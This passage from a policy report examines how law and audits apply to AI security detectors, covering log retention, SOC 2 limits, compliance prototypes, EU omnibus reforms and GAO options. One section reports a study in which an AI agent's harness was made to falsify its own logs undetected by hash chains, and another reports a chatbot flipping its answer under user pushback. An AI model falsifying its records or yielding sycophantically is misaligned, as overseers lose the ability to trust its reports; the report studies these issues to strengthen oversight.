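| Audit logs from card systems | 12 months, with the latest three months ready to search |
| Other login and file-access logs | Six months |
| Email metadata of staff in Italy | 21 days, unless a union agreement or official permission allows longer |
| Decrypted web content | Delete immediately unless it is malicious |
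| Complete record of a suspension | One year after the case closes, or until any dispute ends |
| Monthly error rates without personal data | As long as they are useful |

PCI DSS is a contractual standard, so it cannot override the GDPR. The firm still has to justify keeping logs for 12 months, but CNIL's range supports that period. The firm should not keep every laptop log that long just because a single storage setting is simpler.

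Six months may be too short to discover a patient intruder. The firm could keep specific older records if it has evidence of an attack, and CNIL accepts longer storage for investigating past intrusions when the firm documents its reasons. Keeping all telemetry indefinitely in case someone needs it would be much harder to justify.

Deletion can also break a hash chain. To avoid this, the firm can store personal records separately and put only a case number and a hash in the chain. It can then delete a record without changing the chain. The hash should include a random value that the firm deletes along with the record. Otherwise, someone might recover a simple record by guessing its contents and comparing hashes.

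### What security certificates leave untested

Vendors often answer audit requests with a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. These are useful evidence about how the company is run, but they do not show how often its detector is wrong:

| Document | What an outside assessor examines | What it leaves untested for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls for security and, if the vendor includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Usually the rate of missed attacks and wrongful blocks |
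| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The system for managing information security risks | Whether a particular alert or suspension was correct |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The system for managing AI, including risk assessments and controls | Whether a particular model is accurate enough |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a vendor's controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. A Type 2 report might show that the vendor approved 25 sampled model updates before release, but not that the updates improved detection.

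Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Trust OS* that SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI, so the auditor has to interpret the general ones. A vendor could include a detection target among its processing controls, but the payments firm should not assume that it has. The firm should check which services and dates the report covers, read any exceptions and ask separately for detection tests. A certificate for the vendor's main office could leave out the new investigation agent.

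### Software that writes compliance evidence

Collecting evidence by hand typically takes more than 100 hours per audit, according to Bandara and colleagues. Two recent prototypes are meant to automate parts of this work.

Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, connected an intrusion detector to a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The system handles each alert in five stages:

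1. A language model describes the suspected attack.
2. A search finds the three most similar controls in the catalogue.
3. The language model ranks those controls and gives each a confidence score.
4. Fixed templates turn usable details, such as a web address, into new detection rules.
5. The system installs the rules on the detector.

In a test on two virtual machines with eight simulated attacks and three harmless activities, ACE processed all eight attack alerts and raised no new alerts for the harmless activities. Three of the attacks led to a total of six new rules, all of which ACE installed. The whole run took about 173 seconds.

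These results are weak evidence of accuracy. ACE produced no false positives in three harmless tests, but the same calculation as before puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at about 63%. One of the eight "attacks" was an ordinary ping, which administrators use to check whether a machine is reachable. ACE retrieves three controls for every alert, so its 100% mapping rate does not show that the controls were relevant. The confidence scores, which averaged 0.87, came from the language model, not from expert reviewers.

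ACE has a more serious weakness as an audit tool. It skips an alert if it has already processed one with the same signature number. This saves money, but a second attack of the same type, perhaps on a different employee, would get no compliance record of its own. The prototype also installs rules without human approval, though the researchers recommend adding human approval for high-impact changes.

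*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) encodes 26 requirements from the GDPR and three security frameworks, including ISO/IEC 27001, and checks evidence against fixed rules. One rule for the GDPR's security duty requires encryption of stored data, encryption of data in transit and at least 95% coverage. An invented energy company met the first two conditions but had only 85% coverage, so AspisAI rated it partially compliant and reported the missing condition. Because the fixed rules always give the same result for the same evidence, AspisAI is easier to audit than ACE.

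AspisAI gave the expected answer in all 11 evaluations of the invented company, including three with deliberate gaps, but the same author wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers. Four of AspisAI's seven links between security frameworks exactly matched NIST's own, and the other three pointed to related controls. In a test with outside data on a real software project, AspisAI found two genuine gaps: unsigned releases and unfixed vulnerabilities in components.

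AspisAI accepts declared evidence without proof, so if the payments firm entered "95% of staff use multifactor authentication", the tool would treat that as true. In numeric checks, it also cannot distinguish missing evidence from evidence of failure. It could help an auditor find gaps faster, but someone still has to compare the declared figures with the source systems.

### Can an AI-written record be evidence?

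A record written by an AI tool is good evidence of what the tool reported, but weak evidence that the report is true or complete. This applies to both an agent's written summary and the log kept by the software that runs the agent.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an AI program that writes its own log falsify that log in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain passed verification every time because the program had written the false entries before calculating the hashes. Even without modification, one widely used program omitted rejected tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs.

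Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records. When researchers altered 115 records, two of the three language models tested detected about half of the changes. The third detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human reviewers detected 37% of the changes.

Comparing records with a separate log worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between the program and the model, and the actions on the computer, from outside the program. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The tests covered short coding tasks, so results could differ for security agents.

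The payments firm could use the original logins in the SIEM, the account system's log and the model company's copies of calls to its model as separate records. These records are less useful if the vendor controls all of them. They are also further copies of personal data, so the firm should store only the fields needed for comparison and delete them on schedule.

An agent's own log may be more convincing as evidence against the firm than for it. Suppose the firm claims that people approve every account suspension. If the log records a suspension without the required approval, and the account system confirms both the suspension and the missing approval, that one case disproves the claim. A log with no such case would not prove the claim, because the agent could have left one out.

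## What reforms would make the rules fit better?

The reforms under discussion would make it easier to train detectors, report attacks and reuse audits. None clearly settles when a tool may lock someone out on its own, although proposals to limit automated responses come closest. Several also depend on an agreed way to test detectors, which does not yet exist.

### The EU data omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The EU has already adopted the changes to the AI Act, in Regulation 2026/1744, but is still negotiating the changes to the rules on data protection and incident reporting.

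The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on these remaining parts on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table draws on accounts of that position in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
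|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrow it for companies that cannot identify the person | Keep the definition and add wording on pseudonymisation |
| Training and running AI | Confirm legitimate interest as a possible legal basis | Keep the clause and refer to existing safeguards |
| Sensitive data in AI | Add an exception to the general ban | Keep the exception with more safeguards |
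| Automated decisions | Make the contract exception easier to use | No change reported; an early compromise dropped the rewrite |
| Incident reports | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point per country and an EU information point |
| Reading data on devices | Ease the consent rules and let browsers signal people's choices | Keep the ePrivacy Directive but add exceptions, including for device security |

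The exception for device security would make it clearer whether security software on company laptops needs the user's consent. It would probably cover a malware scan, but it fits behaviour analytics less well, because counting the files that the finance employee opens protects the firm's data more than her laptop.

The exception for sensitive data could help a firm that decrypts web traffic and accidentally collects some health or trade union data. But it would also give firms less reason to exclude traffic to clinics and unions from decryption, so the safeguards matter a great deal.

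The changes to the definition of personal data and the rules on AI training would affect detectors less than the debate suggests. The *EDPS v SRB* ruling already lets some coded data fall outside the GDPR, and a vendor can already rely on legitimate interest to train a model if it passes the balancing test. The new clause on AI training would give vendors more certainty, mainly when they pool telemetry from many customers.

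The Commission's rewrite of Article 22 would have let a company use the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. This would have helped the payments firm lock out customers automatically, but it would not have helped with staff, because their employment contracts hardly require automatic lockouts.

A narrower amendment would fit security tools better. Article 22 of the GDPR has an exception for decisions authorised by law, so DORA and NIS2 could allow tools to lock a person out automatically for, say, 30 minutes, as long as the person is notified immediately and only a human can extend the lockout. The Commission's proposal contains no such clause.

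### One reporting point or 27

The Commission's single entry point would have changed where companies report attacks, but mostly not what they report or when. In the earlier example of a breach that required ten reports, the firm and its vendor would still have had to prepare nearly all of them. The Commission also proposed limiting GDPR breach reports to high-risk cases and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The theft of customers' bank details would probably still count as high-risk, so the firm would still have to report it, but would have an extra day to do so.

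White reports that the Council preferred national entry points because they can reflect differences between national laws. For a firm based in one country, a national portal would be nearly as convenient as an EU one. A company operating in ten countries would benefit less from national portals, although the Council also wants common rules for cross-border reports. National portals have one security advantage, since a single EU portal would hold details of unfixed weaknesses from across the continent and be an obvious target for attackers.

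A common notification form and a common set of deadlines would save the most work. The Council's mandate includes provisions "towards a harmonised framework" for notification, and their value will depend on whether they make the laws require the same information.

### Who supports the omnibus

Business groups broadly welcomed the Commission's plans and have complained that the Council is weakening them. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat during the negotiations a step in completely the wrong direction. But Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solved (White).

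Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups see the package as a major loss of protection. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls the AI clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb argues that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, and that the safeguards the Council added already apply. It also expects US companies to benefit most because they have more data and capital.

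noyb is right that a reference to an existing right adds no protection. Its claim that almost any use would become lawful probably goes too far, because Rudl reports that the legal basis would remain Article 6 of the GDPR, including people's right to object. If the clause relies on Article 6 in full, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. The economic argument is plausible for security tools, since a vendor with thousands of customers can train on far more telemetry than a new European competitor.

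*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights and could make misuse of data at work harder to uncover. The Council also wants to simplify how organisations deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. If that made it easier to refuse the finance employee's request for her own login records, she could lose the quickest way to show that the detector had put her in the wrong country.

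Berjon finds in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that a few provisions simplify the law and make it more reliable, but that a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims. The effect on detectors is likely to be similarly mixed, since the device exception solves a problem but resolving the dispute over the definition of personal data would help very little.

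Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Germany had wanted an impact assessment first (Rudl). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two institutions can start only after that. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses by their effect on privacy. On GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left all have positive scores. The scores reflect the campaigners' own view of privacy, so they are a better guide to where the groups disagree than to which amendments are good.

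### A new US agency or clearer guidance

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want the US Congress to rebuild the rules for technology and create an expert agency instead of continuing to adapt old laws. Their paper, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compares technology policy to software that engineers have patched for too long. It argues that each law written for another industry or purpose makes the next patch harder.

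The diagnosis suits detectors well, because a US company has to fit its monitoring into exceptions to wiretapping law, a 2015 information-sharing law and several sector rules. But a new agency would take years to set up, and Congress has recently managed only short extensions of the 2015 law. Companies would also have one more regulator to answer to, unless the new agency replaced some existing ones.

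The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours market-based policy, argues in comments to NIST that privacy and communications laws rarely prohibit security monitoring outright, and that the main barrier to monitoring AI agents is uncertainty about overlapping laws. If so, official examples of lawful monitoring would solve much of the problem with little effort. They would not help a person whom a detector wrongly locks out, because she would still lack rights even if the law were clearer.

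### GAO's 16 options

The US Government Accountability Office's assessment, published on 20 November 2026, considers the tools directly. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a meeting of experts over several days. Its finding that regulation is fragmented reflects the view of several of these experts. GAO presents 16 options as a menu for lawmakers, agencies, standards bodies and companies, and does not recommend any one of them:

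| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Close gaps in guidance and practice | Harmonise cybersecurity requirements; share threat information better; close gaps in AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices better |
| Fill research gaps | Study safe adoption of AI; improve identity management for AI agents; expand AI testing environments |
| Govern tools throughout their life | Keep a deterministic fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions; buy AI according to risk; validate outputs before and during deployment; check whether the tools add value; appoint a senior official for AI privacy risks; restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions pending certification |
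| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain current security skills; build AI expertise |

Better basic security is the least controversial option. GAO describes an attack from February 2026 in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices with weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. Requiring a second factor would probably have stopped much of the attack without profiling anyone.

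Human authorisation, a fallback and restrictions until certification would change what a detector may do, so they matter most for the people it could block. All three have to work against attackers who increasingly use AI.

### Human approval and fast attacks

Requiring a person to authorise consequential actions would make a named person responsible for decisions such as the finance employee's suspension. If that person properly reviewed the decision, it would also no longer be solely automated.

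Human oversight slows the response of AI security tools. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a review of more than 40 regulatory documents, describes a "human oversight paradox", in which laws demand human control of systems designed to act alone. Industry testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that attackers can use AI agents to exploit slow patching, overworked security teams and human response time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also expect AI-driven attacks on a scale that human defenders cannot handle without AI.

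The finance employee's account opened 400 files in an hour, so waiting 15 minutes for approval would expose about 100 more. An automated intruder copying ten files a second would take 9,000 in that time.

The firm can avoid losing 9,000 files without giving the detector unlimited power. If its systems limit everyone to 100 files an hour, the intruder can open no more than 100 an hour while the analyst decides. The detector could also impose a short block immediately and let a person decide whether to extend it. Actions that are hard to undo, such as wiping a laptop, should need approval first, because a mistake could destroy the employee's work and the evidence needed to clear her.

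The staffing cost also depends on which actions count as consequential. In the earlier example, reviewing every daily alert would take 84 hours, but an analyst could review the about 19 logins that had a second sign of an attack in just over an hour and a half. Someone would still have to be available at night, which is expensive for a small firm. A good rule would therefore define consequential actions by how long they last, how easily the firm can reverse them and how many people they affect.

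### A fallback that follows fixed rules

GAO defines a fallback as a predefined alternative that keeps a critical function running if the AI is unavailable, fails or behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. The fallback can be a rule-based tool or a manual procedure. SEUXDR, the AI-augmented SIEM described earlier, already switches to fixed rules if its language model stops responding.

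A fixed rule can block an account as quickly as a model can, so attack speed is a weak objection here. Fixed rules are also easier to explain and replay. The main drawbacks are maintaining a second system and missing attacks that no rule describes. Manual procedures are much slower and work only if staff keep practising them, so this option depends partly on GAO's separate proposal to maintain current skills.

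Knowing when to switch to the fallback is a harder problem. An outage is obvious, but an agent that closes alerts about real attacks looks as if it is working. The firm could run a harmless simulated attack every hour and switch if the agent misses several in a row.

Suppose the detector normally catches 95% of these simulations, and its misses are independent. If the firm switches after two consecutive misses, it will do so by chance about once every 17 days. If it waits for three, it will switch by chance only about once a year, but a detector that has failed completely could go unnoticed for up to three hours. The firm can shorten that delay by testing more often, but this will also cause more false switches.

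A fallback requirement would make most sense for login systems, payment controls and industrial equipment. The payments firm should also choose what the fallback does when it cannot tell whether activity is legitimate. Blocking every unusual login would protect the files but could lock out thousands of customers while the firm's best tool is out of action.

### Restricting unpredictable AI

GAO's strictest option would restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI, such as language-model agents, in consequential functions until someone certifies it.

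One serious reason for caution is that a vendor's update can reach thousands of customers at once, so a bad update could isolate machines across all of them before anyone notices. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate. An AI decision did not cause the crash, but the incident shows how far one mistake in a security product can spread.

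However, nobody yet knows what a certificate should test. Like GAO, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted way to evaluate such AI. It also finds no clear guarantees about how generative AI will behave. A temporary restriction could therefore last for years. Attackers would not face it, and the report predicts that AI will favour them in the near term.

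Frequent updates make certification even harder. By the earlier calculation, it takes 300 correct lockouts to rule out an error rate above about 1%. At 19 lockouts a day, the payments firm would need 16 days to collect them. If the vendor replaces the model each week, the evidence would always be about an old version. Testers could use recorded or simulated cases instead, but the certificate's reliability would then depend on the quality of those cases.

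The option also targets predictability, which is the wrong property. A slightly variable agent that rarely makes mistakes may treat a night worker better than a deterministic tool that locks her out every evening. Regulators would do better to base conditions on the action a tool takes and its measured error rate.

One workable reform would expand an AI agent's permissions in stages. A new agent could first give advice, then impose temporary blocks that analysts can reverse, and act more freely only after it has performed reliably. Certifiers could assess how the vendor tests updates and withdraws bad ones, so that a routine update would not need a new certificate. This would delay useful tools much less than a general restriction, while still keeping untested agents away from a power station's controls.

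### Shared standards in the United States

Common standards could reduce the money and time companies spend complying with several sets of rules. An article in Lawfare cites estimates that some large firms spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets on compliance reports, and that some bank security executives spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on compliance. These figures describe particular firms and executives, so they probably overstate the burden on an average company.

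Companies do face duplicate requirements. According to the OECD, they complain of repeated assessments that cover substantially the same information. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, used AI to compare 304 US regulations and placed 144 of them in the category of security planning. The group counts similarly worded rules as functional duplicates, but such rules can impose different duties, so its comparison is better for finding possible overlap than for measuring it.

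NIST has been preparing two voluntary tools that could help. One, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The second task covers detectors directly. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025.

The other tool is control overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security safeguards to particular uses of AI. A concept paper from August 2025 proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The payments firm's behaviour analytics would fit the predictive overlay, and its investigation agent would fit the single-agent overlay. FedRAMP takes its list of 323 controls from the same catalogue, so finished overlays could fit into assessments that vendors already undergo.

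A preliminary draft and a concept paper do not give an auditor a fixed standard to test against. Even finished guidance would do little to harmonise the rules unless regulators adopted it. Route Fifty's *Cyber framework harmonization is a thorny, yet not intractable issue, experts say* (2026) describes an earlier GAO study of federal agencies that exchange data with the states. The agencies' security rules had conflicting technical thresholds, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account, and some did not fully address NIST's existing guidelines. In 2024, GAO found that harmonisation had begun but that significant work remained.

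Congress or the White House could require agencies to accept evidence based on the NIST profile unless they publish a reason for asking for more. Companies would probably support this, while regulators might object that a hospital and a power station need different safeguards. Regulators could keep those differences and still share one definition of an incident and one format for logs.

### European certification

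The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a system of voluntary security certificates. In December 2020, ENISA drafted a scheme for cloud services with basic, substantial and high levels of assurance. An EU-wide certificate could save the US cloud company from repeating similar audits in each country and give the payments firm better evidence for its supplier checks.

The scheme stalled, mainly over whether the highest level should require protection from foreign laws. France supported such a requirement, partly because of orders under the US CLOUD Act. The Netherlands and several other countries worried about losing access to leading services, and a 2024 draft removed the requirement. Most US providers could not have met it without restructuring their European business, but without it a certificate does little to show whether US authorities could access data.

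In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. ENISA would normally have 12 months to prepare a new certification scheme, and certificates could cover a company's overall security as well as products and services. The proposal also includes measures against high-risk suppliers from outside the EU. Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal.

Faster certification schemes would help vendors whose products change often. A certificate for overall security could reduce repeated checks under NIS2. Neither would show the payments firm how many attacks its detector misses unless the scheme included a detection test.

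Testing how well these tools detect attacks would be expensive but possible. A laboratory would need to run about 290 representative attacks against each detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that catches 70% of attacks from one that catches 80%. Vendors might tune their tools to a published list of attacks, so the laboratory would have to keep part of the list secret and replace it regularly. A shared European test would spread the cost across thousands of customers, few of whom could afford it alone.

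### Can AI make harmonisation less urgent?

Healey and Pearl (2026) argue in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that AI can remove much of the cost of fragmented rules, which they call the "harmonization tax". They attribute this cost to rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. They expect AI to help most with duplicative and burdensome rules, and think most of the benefit does not require the most advanced agents. They still want smarter regulation, but think harmonization matters less now than it ever has.

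If a firm spends 40% of its security budget on compliance and AI halves that cost, the share left for actual security rises from 60% to 80%, an increase of a third. This approach has a large advantage over every other reform because no legislature has to act first.

Applied to the payments firm, the argument works better for some kinds of rule than for others:

| Kind of rule | Example | What AI could do |
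|---|---|---|
| Duplicative | Several authorities want reports on one breach | Draft each report from one set of verified facts |
| Conflicting | A security team wants old email metadata that Italian guidance says to delete after 21 days | Point out the conflict, but not resolve it |
| Misaligned | EU laws classify the same detector in different ways | Match the terms and list the differences |
| Overly detailed | Long lists of controls for a cloud service | Fill in forms and find missing evidence |
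| Burdensome | Audits that take more than 100 hours of collecting evidence | Gather and sort most of the records |

AI can therefore reduce paperwork much more than it can reduce legal conflict, since no amount of drafting would let the firm both keep and delete the same record. Ramzanali and Lenhart's comparison also reveals a political risk. If software makes bad rules cheap to follow, companies have less reason to press for their repeal, and lawmakers can keep adding to them.

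### Evidence from compliance checkers

Existing tools give some idea of how far automated compliance has come. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 online tools that help companies find out what the AI Act requires of them. They selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular, able to carry out an assessment and based on the final text of the law. One had about 344,000 visits in May 2026.

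The researchers wrote six test cases, including a recruitment tool, a customer-service chatbot and an email spam filter. They ran each through eight questionnaire-based checkers, which produced 48 reports, and also compared which parts of the law each of the 12 tools covered.

The tools were much better at classifying a system than at explaining what to do next. Ten of the 12 covered prohibited uses and the high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, such as logging, human oversight and accuracy. A vendor could therefore learn that its insider-threat tool was high-risk without finding out what it had to build to comply.

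The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word of doubt or condition, such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is appropriate, because a checker does not know every fact, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would settle the question. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction, though most of those stated a legal duty.

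Tao and colleagues found individual mistakes but did not calculate an overall error rate, because the right answer often depends on facts and exceptions outside the test cases. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but the same chatbot running on GPT-5 correctly classified it as high-risk. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

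This is weak evidence against Healey and Pearl. Only two of the 12 tools used AI, and all 48 reports came from questionnaires that follow preset rules. The study also covered free tools for the AI Act, not paid software for cybersecurity reports. The GPT-5 result even suggests that better models will fix some of the errors.

None of the checkers in the study tested whether a user's description was complete and consistent, and a better model alone will not solve that problem. A vendor could describe its detector as "solely for cybersecurity" and leave out that personnel departments use its scores. The checker might then apply the law correctly to an inaccurate description of the product. The study also did not test the hard cases in this field. Its closest test case to a detector was the spam filter, which official material treats as minimal-risk.

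Using a checker can create a security risk, because the firm may have to send an outside company details of how its defences work. The researchers recommend that checkers validate user input and save the facts, assumptions and reasoning behind each result. Connecting a checker to source systems, which the AspisAI prototype still lacks, would help even more, because the checker could then compare the firm's claims with its records.

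The payments firm could reasonably let an AI tool draft its incident reports if someone checks them against the original logs. But it should not let the tool rely on the vendor's sales brochure to decide whether the detector is high-risk.
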